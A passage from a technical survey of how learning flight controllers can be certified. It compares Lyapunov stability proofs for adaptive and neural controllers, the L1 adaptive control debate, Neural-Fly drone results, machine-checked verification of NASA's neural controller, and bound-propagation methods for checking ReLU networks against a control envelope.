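|---|---|
| Show during development that the learning algorithm is stable and converges | Lyapunov proofs, stated limits on operating conditions and learned values, designs with known proofs |
| Keep it stable and convergent in operation | Limiters on inputs and learned parameters, confidence measures, monitors with recovery logic |
| Let it control the aircraft only when appropriate | Engagement logic that uses health data and confidence measures |
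| Avoid dangerous transients when it engages or disengages | Gradual fading between controllers, learning before engagement |
| Stop it from learning noise or drifting away from a good solution | A dead band on the inputs, Bayesian updates that require enough variety in the data |

The study includes a notice that it is not FAA policy, and Wilkinson and colleagues say they ran out of resources before completing the list. The list is still useful as a checklist because it includes failures that a stability theorem alone would not cover.

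### Bounded parameters and learning in time

Wilkinson and colleagues began by requiring that parameters stay within predetermined ranges that guarantee stability. Testing fixed settings is not enough to establish such a range. Every setting on the straight line between A₁ and A₂ is stable when held fixed, so an engineer who tested a fine grid of them would approve the whole range. But the state could still diverge as the parameters moved, even if a limiter kept them within the range. Guaranteeing stability requires either a common Lyapunov function for the whole range or a limit on how fast the parameters may move within it.

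The plant also has to survive until the learning takes effect. In the pitch example, the damaged aircraft's deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step under the old gain of 0.4, so a deviation of one degree passes the ten-degree limit at the 25th step. At ten steps a second, learning has less than 2.5 seconds to prevent this, and a theorem that the error tends to zero as time goes to infinity does not show that it will. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore call for a stated maximum convergence time and for adaptation gains that balance stability against speed.

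A deadline also makes it possible to check convergence in flight. Rushby (2008) points out in *Runtime Certification* that monitoring can ensure only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Without a deadline, convergence is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite record can show that it has been violated. "The error falls below half a degree within two seconds" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect when it fails.

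### Engagement and handover

Switching from a fixed controller to a learned one can jolt the aircraft if the two are giving different commands. The usual cure is a fader, which reduces one command and increases the other over a second or two. The controllers in between are new versions, though, and they need not be stable. Take a plant with two independent commands and suppose that the closed-loop matrices under the two controllers are

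[[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and [[−1, 0], [10, −1]]

Both matrices are stable, with eigenvalues of −1. Halfway through the fade from one to the other, the matrix is [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], whose eigenvalues are 4 and −6. If the fade paused there for a second, some deviations would grow more than fiftyfold. A quick fade limits this growth but brings back some of the jolt. The proof about the joint state therefore has to cover the fade.

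Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest letting the algorithm learn before it engages, which removes the need to inject test signals at that moment. This helps only if the data collected earlier in the flight are varied enough. A smooth cruise may not provide that variety, and after sudden damage the earlier data no longer match how the aircraft behaves.

### Noise, deadlines and early warning

Sensor noise can move the parameters even when the plant is behaving well. The rule from the previous section adds 0.6x² to the gain at every step, where x is the measured deviation. If noise alone keeps x at about 0.05, the gain rises by 0.0015 a step. At ten steps a second, it climbs from 1 to the stability limit of 2.2 in 80 seconds. A dead band prevents this by switching learning off when the measured deviation is below, say, 0.1, but the controller then never learns to correct errors smaller than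 that.

Some disturbances are too large for a dead band to filter out, but the controller still shouldn't learn from them. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* separates transients from real failures by how abnormal the data are and how long the abnormality lasts. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult because it may take time to tell whether a disturbance is temporary, while an extreme one needs a response as soon as possible.

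Late computation can undo a proof as well. In the loop x(next) = 1.2x + u, a gain of 1.5 shrinks every deviation to 0.3 of its size. If the computer falls behind and the elevator receives the command from one step earlier, the loop becomes

x(next) = 1.2x − 1.5·x(previous)

and oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 22% a step. The delay narrows the range of stable gains from between 0.2 and 2.2 to between 0.2 and 1. Wilkinson and colleagues put limits on computing resources under their first objective, but they also found a gap in the available tools for showing the worst-case execution time of the code on its actual processor.

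Safety checks need computing time too. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced the running time of a program that detects unfamiliar data from order n³ to order n^(3/2) log n, where n is the number of data points, so that it could run in real time. For 800 points, ignoring constant factors, the number of operations falls from about 500 million to a few hundred thousand.

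How quickly such a program has to react depends on the plant. Suppose a fallback controller can rescue the damaged aircraft in the pitch example from deviations of up to five degrees. A deviation that starts at one degree is still below five after 16 steps and above it after 17. If the monitor takes ten steps to distinguish damage from a gust, six steps remain for the handover.

*An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, reports tests of a novelty detector on an F-15 simulator running at 20 frames a second. They gave the detector 40 seconds of normal flight data, then simulated two failures halfway through ten-second runs. In one, the left stabilator (a movable tail surface) stuck at three degrees, and in the other the right aileron lost half its surface. The detector's novelty scores were highest after the failures, and higher for the damaged aileron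 than for the stuck stabilator. Both failures were abrupt, so the tests give little evidence of how soon the detector would notice a gradual change in the plant.

### Missing measures of test coverage

Testers of ordinary software keep their work finite in two ways. They group inputs that the program should treat alike into equivalence classes and test a few from each class. They also use structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code the tests have run.

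In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that both techniques need counterparts for the learned state space, the set of all values that the learned parameters can take, but they found none. The parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow range contains infinitely many versions of the controller. Code coverage doesn't distinguish between them, because a network with dangerous weights runs the same lines of code as one with good weights.

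A useful measure of coverage has to include paths through the learned state space, together with the plant states along them, because the divergence comes from the order and timing of the parameter changes. Covering classes of parameter values would not be enough, since A₁ and A₂ would both belong to the class of stable settings, and testing each would count as full coverage but miss the divergence.

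Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that certification must rest mainly on analysis, with analysis also guiding the tests, and that this would need no major change to the regulatory framework. They may be right about the rules, but the engineering was less ready. They also say that some of the necessary tools did not exist, and they recommend trying the whole method on a real adaptive controller.

### One specification for every version

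Analysis needs a specification that stays the same while the program changes. A specification can be a relation R that lists the permitted outputs for each input. A program refines R if it produces a permitted output for every input that R covers. Many different programs can refine the same R, so refinement suits a program that keeps changing. Mili and colleagues proposed a framework that uses refinement calculi, which are sets of rules for proving that one description refines another, to reason about online learning. They reported preliminary results on neural networks.

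What R contains makes a large difference. Sheldon and Mili rank the specifications a verifier might use, from strongest to weakest: the exact function the program computes as written, the requirements it was written to meet, and a safety property it should preserve even when it is otherwise incorrect. Learning changes the exact function at every update, but the safety property can stay the same for the controller's whole life.

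Even a fixed requirement may be too strict for every version to meet. Just after a tail breaks, the active controller still has the parameters for an intact aircraft, so its commands are wrong. Sheldon and Mili describe a weaker goal that fits this case, recoverability preservation, which a program meets if its errors leave the system in a state from which a correct result is still possible. In the pitch example, the deviation grows at the first step after the damage, which violates the performance requirement but preserves recoverability.

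Refinement has to be combined with an argument about the plant. If R only requires each version to give a stable loop when held fixed, A₁ and A₂ both satisfy it. R has to restrict commands tightly enough that every sequence of permitted commands keeps the plant safe.

### From a guarantee about the controller to one about the aircraft

A control envelope is a specification of that kind. It lists, for each state of the plant, the commands that are safe to give. Take the plant from the previous section with gusts of up to 1 and a limit of 5 on the deviation:

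x(next) = 1.2x + u + d, with |d| ≤ 1

Suppose that when |x| ≤ 5, the envelope permits exactly the commands u for which |1.2x + u| ≤ 4. The next deviation is then at most 4 + 1 = 5, so the plant stays within its limit forever, whichever controller issues the commands. The control law u = −kx always satisfies the envelope if |1.2 − k| ≤ 0.8, that is, if the gain k is between 0.4 and 2.0. If a limiter keeps the gain in this range, the learning rule can change it however often and abruptly without taking the plant outside its limit.

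The argument has two parts that different people could check. One group proves that the limiter works, without studying the aircraft. Another proves that the envelope is safe, without studying the learning rule. Rushby writes the combined result as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the system S together prove the requirement R. (These A's are assumptions and have nothing to do with the matrices above.) In the example, the assumptions are that the deviation starts within 5, that gusts never exceed 1, and that the plant's coefficient is 1.2. S is the control law with its limiter, and R is the limit on the deviation. Rushby prefers this form to arguments that qualify their conclusions with words such as "presumably". It puts the doubts into explicit assumptions, which engineers can examine one by one and sometimes check in flight, and an automated prover can check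 the rest.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL* (2024) applies the same division of labour to neural networks. A theorem prover first shows that a control envelope is safe for a model of the plant. A second tool converts the envelope into a property relating the network's inputs to its outputs, and a network-verification program checks that property. Together, these steps prove that the closed loop stays safe for unlimited time, without analysing the network and the plant together. If learning changes the weights, the new weights must also be shown to satisfy the property.

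### Where the composition fails

Guarantees about different parts of the loop can depend on each other. Without a limiter, the gain stays bounded only if the deviations do, and the deviations stay bounded only if the gain does. This circularity is harmless if both bounds hold at the start and each bound at the next step relies only on the bounds at the present one, because the proof can then proceed step by step. The argument for the set k + 1.25x² ≤ 1.9 works this way. The same argument doesn't work for convergence. If the learning settles once the plant has settled, and the plant settles once the learning has, it is still possible that neither ever settles.

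Damage causes a different kind of failure, in which the limiter works exactly as proved but the assumption about the plant is false. If the plant's coefficient rises from 1.2 to 1.5 while the gain is 0.4, a deviation of 5 and a gust of 1 lead to a deviation of 6.5. A designer can prepare for this by narrowing the permitted gains to between 0.7 and 2.0, a range that is safe for every coefficient from 1.2 to 1.5.

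That repair works only when a single fixed gain would be safe for every aircraft in the range. Here, any fixed gain between 0.7 and 2.0 would have been safe, so the safety argument does not depend on the learning, which affects only performance. If the possible coefficients span more than 1.6, no single gain satisfies the envelope for all of them. The permitted range of gains then has to change with what the controller has learned about the plant, and the proof of safety has to show that it learned correctly and soon enough. The two groups of checkers therefore cannot work separately in the cases where a fixed controller is inadequate.

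The list of assumptions can also be incomplete. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 that lost two engines because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one judged healthier could not put its output on the data bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. Checking each computer against its low-level requirements would not have revealed the problem, because the requirements themselves were at fault.

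Even an assumption that everyone knows about may be impossible to monitor. In another of Rushby's cases, also from 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth restarted the unit that supplies its air and motion data while two of the unit's accelerometers were faulty. The restart algorithm assumed that at most one was. The autopilot responded to essentially random readings, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. Rushby says that monitoring the assumption directly would not have been feasible, because systems cannot always detect which of their components are faulty.

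Both aircraft had certified software, but neither had a learning controller. Assumptions are harder to write for a learning controller, and how much harder depends on its design. In *Certifying for the Unexpected*, Rushby places adaptive systems on a range from those that tune parameters within a fixed model to those that learn without any model. If the controller tunes parameters, the verifier can assume that the real aircraft matches the model for some value of those parameters. Model-free learning provides no such assumption, so a proof about the aircraft needs a plant model from another source.

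## The case for proving the learning rule once

When a controller tunes parameters within a fixed model, the formula that does the tuning, called the learning rule, never changes. Adaptive-control theorists therefore prove at the design stage that the plant and the learning rule are stable together, so nobody has to examine each version of the controller separately.

### One Lyapunov function for the plant and the learning

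The standard argument needs only one state variable and one learned gain:

dx/dt = ax + u, u = −kx, dk/dt = γx²

Here x is the deviation and a is a number the designer doesn't know. If a is positive, the deviation grows unless the controller corrects it. The learning rule, with adaptation gain γ, raises the gain k for as long as there is any deviation. Choose any decay rate λ > 0 and let k* = a + λ, the fixed gain that would produce that rate. The designer can't compute k*, because it depends on a, but can still use it in a proof:

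V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

V adds the size of the deviation to the error in the learned gain. Differentiating it gives

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −λx²

The learned gain k has cancelled because theorists choose V first and then pick the learning rule that makes the unknown part cancel.

V never increases, so x and k both stay bounded. V also can't fall below zero, so the integral of λx² over all time is at most V(0). If x kept returning to some fixed nonzero size, the integral would eventually exceed that bound, so x must tend to zero. The proof holds for every a, every starting deviation and every starting gain.

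The proof establishes stability without showing that k reaches k*. The gain rises until it is large enough and then stops rising. Stability therefore requires neither persistent excitation nor the unique correct parameters that Jacklin found hard to specify.

An earlier example applied the same rule in discrete steps, adding 0.6x² to the gain k each time, and the loop became unstable. A stepped loop is stable only while k stays below a limit that the continuous loop doesn't have. The theorem therefore assumes that the computer updates much faster than the plant moves and that the elevator responds at once. Unmodelled dynamics can violate the second assumption.

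### How large the deviation gets first

The same two equations also give the largest deviation on the way to zero. Dividing one by the other and integrating gives

x² = x(0)² + [(a − k(0))² − (a − k)²]/γ

which is largest when k passes a. With a = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0, the peak is the square root of 1 + 1/γ.

| Adaptation gain γ | Peak deviation | Time of peak | Final gain k | Delay the final gain tolerates |
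|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 1.8 s | 2.05 | 0.59 s |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.09 s | 4.32 | 0.32 s |
| 1,000 | 1.0005 | 0.001 s | 32.6 | 0.05 s |

Suppose the deviation must stay below 1.2. With γ = 0.1, it exceeds this limit within 0.2 seconds, although the stability proof holds for this value as well as for γ = 10.

Starting from a smaller deviation hardly reduces the peak. From a deviation of 0.01, the plant with γ = 0.1 still peaks at 3.16, because the gain rises only in response to deviation. V is small only if the deviation and the gain error are both small, and the gain error is large just after damage.

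A designer who can bound a can choose γ to keep the peak within the limit. If a is at most 1, any γ above 2.3 keeps the peak below 1.2, and if a might be as large as 3, γ has to exceed about 20.5. But faster learning results in a higher final gain, so a shorter delay between measurement and command is enough to make the loop unstable. The last column of the table gives this delay with k held at its final value.

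### Neural networks and the error that remains

The argument extends to a neural network if the learning rule adjusts only the output layer. Let the plant be dx/dt = Δ(x) + u, where Δ(x) is again the unknown effect to cancel, and let the command be

u = −λx − Wᵀφ(x)

Wᵀφ(x) is the network's output, as before. Let W* be the best possible weights and ε(x) the approximation error that remains with them. With the learning rule dW/dt = γxφ(x) and

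V = x²/2 + |W − W*|²/(2γ)

the weights cancel as before, because the network's output is linear in W. What remains is

dV/dt = −λx² + x·ε(x)

If the approximation error never exceeds E, V falls whenever the deviation |x| is greater than E/λ. For E = 0.1 and λ = 2, V falls whenever the deviation exceeds 0.05. Below 0.05, V can rise, and the weights may drift without limit while the deviation stays small. Designers change the learning rule to prevent this drift.

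A dead zone stops the learning when the size of the deviation, |x|, is below E/λ. This keeps the weights from drifting, and the deviation settles into the zone. The method works only if the designer knows E.

Projection confines the weights to a set known to contain W*. If no weights in the set are further than D from W*, the deviation eventually satisfies x² ≤ (E/λ)² + D²/γ. With D = 2 and γ = 100, this limits the deviation to at most 0.21.

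Leakage pulls the weights gently back towards zero:

dW/dt = γ(xφ(x) − σW)

Let ρ be the smaller of λ and γσ. Then

dV/dt ≤ −ρV + E²/(2λ) + σ|W*|²/2

With γ = 100, σ = 0.02 and |W*| = 1, the deviation ends up below 0.11. Four-fifths of the constant in this bound comes from the leak, which pulls the weights away from their best values even when the data are good.

Control theorists call this kind of result ultimate boundedness, meaning the state eventually enters a region of known size and stays there. It is weaker than convergence to zero, but a certifier could use it if the region is small enough.

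The bound E holds only over the range of states for which the designers chose the functions φ, because the network may not approximate the unknown function elsewhere. If the initial peak carries the aircraft outside that range, E no longer applies and the proof fails. The designer therefore has to bound the peak before relying on E.

### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control aimed to bound the peak. In *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, Cao and Hovakimyan start from the complaint that conventional adaptive control gives no way to predict behaviour during the transient. *Guaranteed Transient Performance with L1 Adaptive Controller* adds that in many applications a higher adaptation gain improves tracking but makes the command oscillate, which limits how fast the controller can adapt.

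Cao and Hovakimyan let the learning run fast but filter its output. Write the plant as dx/dt = −λx + θx + u, where θ = a + λ is unknown. The controller has three parts:

dx̂/dt = −λx̂ + θ̂x + u
dθ̂/dt = −γx(x̂ − x), with projection
du/dt = −ω(u + θ̂x)

The first line is a predictor, a computer model that forecasts the state from the current estimate θ̂. The second corrects the estimate when the forecast is wrong, with a very large γ. The third is a low-pass filter that makes the command follow the unfiltered command, −θ̂x, only at frequencies below about ω, so rapid swings in the estimate mostly don't reach the elevator.

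The L1 gain of a linear system is the integral of the absolute value of its impulse response, and it equals the largest factor by which the system can multiply the peak of a signal. For stability, Cao and Hovakimyan require that the L1 gain of a certain combination of the filter and the desired dynamics, multiplied by the largest possible θ, be less than 1. In the one-variable case with λ = 1, this gain is 2ω^(−ω/(ω−1)), which is 0.5 at ω = 2 and 0.15 at ω = 10. If a lies between −1 and 1, θ is at most 2, so the condition holds for any ω above 2.

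The theorem then compares the real loop with a reference loop, which has the same filter but uses the true θ. At every moment from the start,

|x − x_ref| ≤ c₁/√γ and |u − u_ref| ≤ c₂/√γ

The designer can bound the constants c₁ and c₂ in advance. Quadrupling γ halves both bounds. Without the filter, c₂ would be infinite, so conventional designs have no comparable guarantee for the command.

The reference loop still depends on the unknown θ, so its response isn't exactly the one the designer asked for. A wider filter brings it closer but leaves less tolerance for delay. This compromise is attractive for verification because it concerns a linear filter, which engineers can analyse with ordinary tools.

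In *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues offer L1 adaptive control as an answer to the certification gaps Jacklin listed. They claim that it guarantees robustness with fast adaptation, guarantees the transient response, and keeps the delay margin above zero however fast the controller learns. They also claim that the response scales predictably with the starting conditions and the pilot's commands. They write that none of this needs persistent excitation, high-gain feedback or gain scheduling.

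The evidence for L1 adaptive control includes a piloted simulation of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a subscale transport aircraft. Pilots had to reach an angle of attack of 8 degrees within a second and hold it for two, while the experimenters gradually removed the aircraft's natural pitch stability. Handling was scored on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (best) to 10 (uncontrollable). With half the stability gone, the conventional controller scored 4 and the L1 controller stayed in the best band of scores. With all of it gone, the L1 controller oscillated somewhat and scored 4, while the aircraft was close to uncontrollable under the conventional controller. The L1 controller used the same filters and adaptation settings in every task. But the pilots flew without training or repetition, and the team calls the results preliminary.

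Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, dispute what the learning contributes. They prove that for a linear plant with constant unknown parameters and a fully measured state, the L1 command is identical to that of a fixed controller plus a term from the estimation error. If the loop stays bounded, that term fades to zero. In the example above with ω = 10, the fixed controller is

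u = v − 10x, dv/dt = −10x

This is an ordinary proportional-integral (PI) controller, which reacts to the present deviation and to its accumulated sum. It doesn't contain the plant parameter a, and it stabilises the plant for every a below 10. Ortega and Panteley also show that if the PI controller fails to stabilise a plant, the L1 controller fails too. The L1 condition is also stricter than necessary. With a = 1, it requires ω above 2, while the PI loop is stable for any ω above 1.

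They think the method's practical successes are unsurprising, because PI control is robust. They also point out that the transient bound requires the predictor to start in the same state as the plant. Any mismatch adds a term to V(0) that a larger γ can't shrink, and a sudden jolt that the predictor doesn't model would create such a mismatch in flight.

Defenders have answered some of the criticism. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) argues that one published critique puts the filter in the wrong place in the loop and so analyses a different controller. The paper concedes that very large adaptation gains produce stiff differential equations, which a computer can solve reliably only in very small time steps. It relies on the filter to keep the resulting oscillations out of the command.

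The equivalence seems hard to avoid for the plants that Ortega and Panteley cover. It weakens L1 control as evidence that theorists can prove learning safe where no fixed controller would be adequate. It doesn't make L1 control unsafe, and a certifier might even welcome a learning controller that behaves like a fixed one.

### Features learned on the ground, weights learned in the air

Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology, keeps the linear output layer but replaces the hand-chosen functions φ with a deep network. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues trained the network on the ground with 12 minutes of flight data, two minutes at each of six wind speeds up to 6.1 metres per second (*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, 2022). The training put everything specific to one wind into the last layer's coefficients and kept the rest of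 the network the same for all winds. In flight, the learning rule adjusts only those coefficients.

The rule uses two errors, the drone's distance from its intended path and the difference between the predicted and measured aerodynamic force. It is regularised, which serves the same purpose as leakage. O'Connell and colleagues claim exponential stability, meaning that errors shrink at least as fast as some decaying exponential, without requiring persistent excitation. They prefer this to asymptotic stability because an asymptotically stable adaptive loop may have no robustness against disturbances.

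They flew a figure of eight in a wind tunnel and measured the mean position error over six laps, here in centimetres:

| Controller | No wind | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 8.5 ± 2.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear controller with integral term | 10.8 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly's rule without learned features | 5.0 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

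A good part of the improvement came from the learned features, since the same rule did clearly worse without them. The L1 controller was barely more accurate than the non-adaptive one in the strongest steady wind, but its error was less than half as large in the varying wind. O'Connell and colleagues explain that methods like L1 estimate the whole force directly and lag behind it. Features trained on a different drone also worked, with a mean error of 9.4 centimetres in the strongest wind.

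The strongest wind in the tests was about twice as fast as any in the training data. A stability theorem of this kind gives an error region whose size depends on the approximation error, which can't be determined from data collected in gentler winds. The tests are good evidence that the approximation error stayed small on these flights, but they don't establish the bound E for a wind of 20 metres per second or a broken propeller.

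Freezing the features was partly a safety decision. In 2022, O'Connell and colleagues wrote that adapting a whole network on board at the speed of the control loop was still impossible on real robots, and that its unpredictable outputs could make the loop unstable. The mathematical difficulty is that a deep network's output is not linear in its inner weights, so they don't cancel out of dV/dt. Let N(x, θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, and θ* the best weights. Then

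N(x, θ*) = N(x, θ) + J(θ* − θ) + R

where J is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. The learning rule dθ/dt = γxJᵀ cancels the term with J and leaves the remainder R, which is at most M|θ − θ*|²/2 for some constant M that measures the network's curvature. The proof has to treat R as extra approximation error.

If E = 0.1, λ = 2, M = 1 and projection keeps the weights within 2 of θ*, V is certain to fall only when the deviation exceeds 1.05. For a linear output layer, this threshold is 0.05. If the weights of the whole network start and stay within 0.2 of θ*, its threshold is 0.06. Stability proofs for whole networks therefore depend heavily on training that brings the weights close to good values before flight.

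Patil and colleagues used a Lyapunov function to derive update laws for both the inner and outer layers of a deep network. In *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, He, Choudhary and Shi (2024) then tested whole-network adaptation on a real quadrotor. Before flight, they trained the network to predict future disturbances from recent flight history. In flight, a learning rule with a stability guarantee updated every layer. In strong, changing wind, the drone tracked its path 19 to 39% better than the classic and learning-based controllers they compared it with. *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026) cites the update laws by Patil and colleagues and offers Lyapunov guarantees for neural ordinary differential equations that learn online. In these models, a network supplies the right-hand side of a differential equation. Concurrent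 learning reuses stored measurements alongside new ones, which can reduce the need for persistent excitation.

In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026), a quadrotor carrying 35% extra payload tracked its path better when it adapted its neural model in flight than when it didn't. This is evidence of better performance with that load, but a stability claim would have to cover untested loads too, so flight results alone would not establish the theorists' case.

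### A machine-checked analysis of NASA's neural flight controller

Long proofs can contain mistakes, so it matters whether a computer can check them. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) analysed a neural controller of the type that NASA had flown on a modified F-15. A reference model turns the pilot's command into desired roll, pitch and yaw rates. A PI controller corrects the difference between desired and actual rates, and a module computes the control-surface positions by inverting a model of the undamaged aircraft. The controller subtracts the neural network's output from the desired acceleration to cancel the effect of damage.

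The gains don't couple the three axes, so Tiwari could treat each one separately. For one axis, let e be the error in the rate, I its integral, L the network's weights, β its basis functions (the φ of the earlier formulas) and f the effect of the damage. The approximation error is n = Lᵀβ − f, and the model is

de/dt = −K_p·e − K_i·I + n
dI/dt = e
dL/dt = −Γβ·[I/K_i + e(1 + 1/K_i)/K_p]

Tiwari's method, bounded verification, searches only for proofs of a fixed form. He chose the template V = e² + bI² and asked whether there are constants for which V falls at some minimum rate whenever the approximation error is within its bound and the tracking error is outside its own. If such constants exist, the tracking error must return inside its bound, because V can't fall below zero. The question can be written as a formula about real numbers that uses "there exist" and "for all", and the program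 QEPCAD can in principle decide any such formula.

QEPCAD found constants that work: b = 10, a minimum rate of 1, and bounds of 1 on both n² and e². This proves that if n² ≤ 1 at all times, the tracking error always returns to e² ≤ 1, whatever the starting weights, basis functions or type of damage.

The result is less about learning than it looks, because the formula covers every possible value of L and doesn't include the learning rule. A rule with the wrong sign would also satisfy the theorem if its approximation error stayed bounded, but keeping that error bounded is the purpose of learning. The theorem also allows |e| to exceed 1 between returns. Ordinary linear analysis gives a stronger bound here. With K_p = 5 and K_i = 10, the L1 gain from n to e is about 0.27, so |e| stays below about 0.27 once the initial transient has died away.

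Tiwari next dropped the assumption about n and tried to prove that e² always returns below a fixed multiple of n². QEPCAD showed that no constants work, because V can fall arbitrarily slowly, so he weakened the property to require only that the error approach the bound in the limit. QEPCAD then returned b = 10 and any multiple above 1/25, and Tiwari states the result as e² ≤ 0.05n². The tracking error falls to about 22% of the approximation error, which is reassuring only if the approximation error is small.

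Anyone can check these constants by differentiating V:

dV/dt = −2K_p·e² + 2en + 2(b − K_i)eI

The last term can be large and positive unless b equals K_i. The rest is negative when |e| exceeds |n|/K_p, so the multiple has to be above 1/K_p². Tiwari's constants therefore correspond to K_p = 5 and K_i = 10. But the K_p and K_i gains printed in the paper are 4.95 and 12.25 for roll, 3.54 and 6.25 for pitch, and 2.83 and 4 for yaw. With those values, b would have to be 12.25, 6.25 and 4, and the multiple would have to exceed 0.04, 0.08 and 0.125, so 0.05 is large enough only for roll. Both theorems keep their form, and Tiwari may have run the tool with other gains.

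The learning rule enters only in his last analysis of this controller. He held the damage f and the basis functions β constant, which makes the whole system linear, with a cubic characteristic polynomial. QEPCAD proved that for all values of β, every real root is negative and every complex root has a negative real part. The system is therefore asymptotically stable and the weights stay bounded. The textbook stability test for a cubic gives the same answer by hand, since it reduces to K_p·K_i + Γ|β|² > 0. (If β is zero, the weights just stay where they are.)

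It is fair to assume that damage stays constant once a wing has broken, but not that the basis functions do, because they depend on the aircraft's rates and commands, which change throughout any manoeuvre. Tiwari calls the assumption strong and leaves weakening it as a challenge. His result has the same gap as checking the matrices A₁ and A₂ one at a time.

The theorists' pencil-and-paper proof covers this case. The weight rule in Tiwari's model is exactly the one that the Lyapunov method produces for this loop. If some constant weights L* reproduce the damage perfectly, the function

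V = zᵀPz + |L − L*|²/Γ, with z = (I, e)

falls at the rate 2(e² + I²), however β moves. So the hand proof allows moving basis functions but needs a perfect match, while the machine-checked one doesn't need a match but holds the basis functions still. Covering moving functions and an imperfect match together would normally require leakage, projection or a dead zone, and the rule in the model has none of them.

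The scale was also small. Tiwari writes that automated tools sometimes failed on models with only five variables, and that QEPCAD was unreliable in practice. His work on a related indirect controller mainly showed how it can fail, because on some data its least-squares estimator never learns the right parameters.

### The objection about speed

Jacklin objects that a Lyapunov proof guarantees only that the system will eventually settle, not how quickly. He is right about the basic theorem, which gives the same guarantee for γ = 0.1 and γ = 10 in the one-variable example.

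The theorists' reply is that better theorems do include the speed. Cao and Hovakimyan's bounds hold from the first instant. Xargay and colleagues regard the first two or three seconds after a failure as the key to safe flight, and they present fast adaptation as the way to keep the aircraft within its known flight envelope during that time. Leakage gives an explicit rate too. In the earlier example with γ = 100, suppose the deviation starts at 1 and the weights start a distance of 1 from W*. Then

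V(t) ≤ 0.505·e^(−2t) + 0.00625

and the deviation is certain to be below 0.18 after two seconds.

Even Tiwari's certificate implies a time limit on recovery. If the tracking error starts at 3 with no accumulated integral, V starts at 9. V falls by at least 1 per second while the error is above 1, so the error must return to 1 within nine seconds. A hand calculation using K_p = 5 and the same bound on n shortens this limit to one second.

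These deadlines apply to the deviation, not the parameters. Jacklin wants proof that the learning converges to the correct values in acceptable time. The theorems generally don't guarantee this without persistent excitation. Xargay and colleagues rule out injecting test signals to provide it, because on a damaged aircraft they could excite structural bending or make a bad situation worse. If the parameters are used only to control the aircraft, a bound on the deviation is probably enough. If another program uses them, for example to work out how tightly the damaged aircraft can turn, their accuracy matters too.

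Every deadline also depends on a number that somebody has to supply, such as the largest possible a or θ, the size of W*, or the bound E on the approximation error. These theorems still improve on a table of stored gains, because they require only a limit on how severe the damage can be. For damage that nobody has listed, engineers have to set that limit by judgement.

Most engineers find Lyapunov arguments hard to follow, and Jacklin also expects that a proof only control specialists understand may not persuade a certification official. Machine-checked certificates could help, because checking that e² + 10I² decreases is far easier than finding that function. The official would still need someone to confirm that the gains in the certificate match those in the aircraft.

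## The case for checking every new version

A proof about a learning rule works best when learning changes only a network's output layer, and it depends on an error bound that somebody has to supply. Formal-methods researchers can avoid both restrictions by treating each new version of the controller as a fixed network with known weights and proving it safe before it takes control. Every change then needs a new proof, but the proof can leave out the learning rule. A bad learning rule would waste time, because the verifier would reject many of its versions, but it could not cause an unsafe version to take control.

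The control envelope for the plant x(next) = 1.2x + u + d, with gusts d of at most 1 and a limit of 5 on the deviation, makes each of these proofs smaller. For each new network, engineers have to show only that

|1.2x + u(x)| ≤ 4 for every x between −5 and 5

### How a program proves something about a network

Many verification tools specialise in networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two of them are enough to show the methods:

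u = −w₁·ReLU(x) + w₂·ReLU(−x)

The weight w₁ is the gain for positive deviations, and w₂ is the gain for negative ones. If both are 1, then u = −x, so 1.2x + u = 0.2x, which never exceeds 1 in size. Nobody can simplify a real network by hand like this, so a program has to bound the output another way.

The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. If x lies between −5 and 5, each ReLU lies between 0 and 5, u lies between −5 and 5, and 1.2x lies between −6 and 6. The sum therefore lies between −11 and 11. This bound is correct but too loose to show that the sum stays within the limit of 4. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, call the cause the dependency problem. The method treats each appearance of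 x as a separate variable, so it allows x to be 5 in one place and −5 in another.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 5)/2 and at least αx, for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting the lines gives

1.2x + u ≤ (0.7 − α)x + 2.5

The bound is 6 with α = 0, which fails, but 2.5 with α = 0.7, which succeeds. By symmetry, the lower bound is then −2.5. Choosing good slopes is one function of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 neural-network verification competition.

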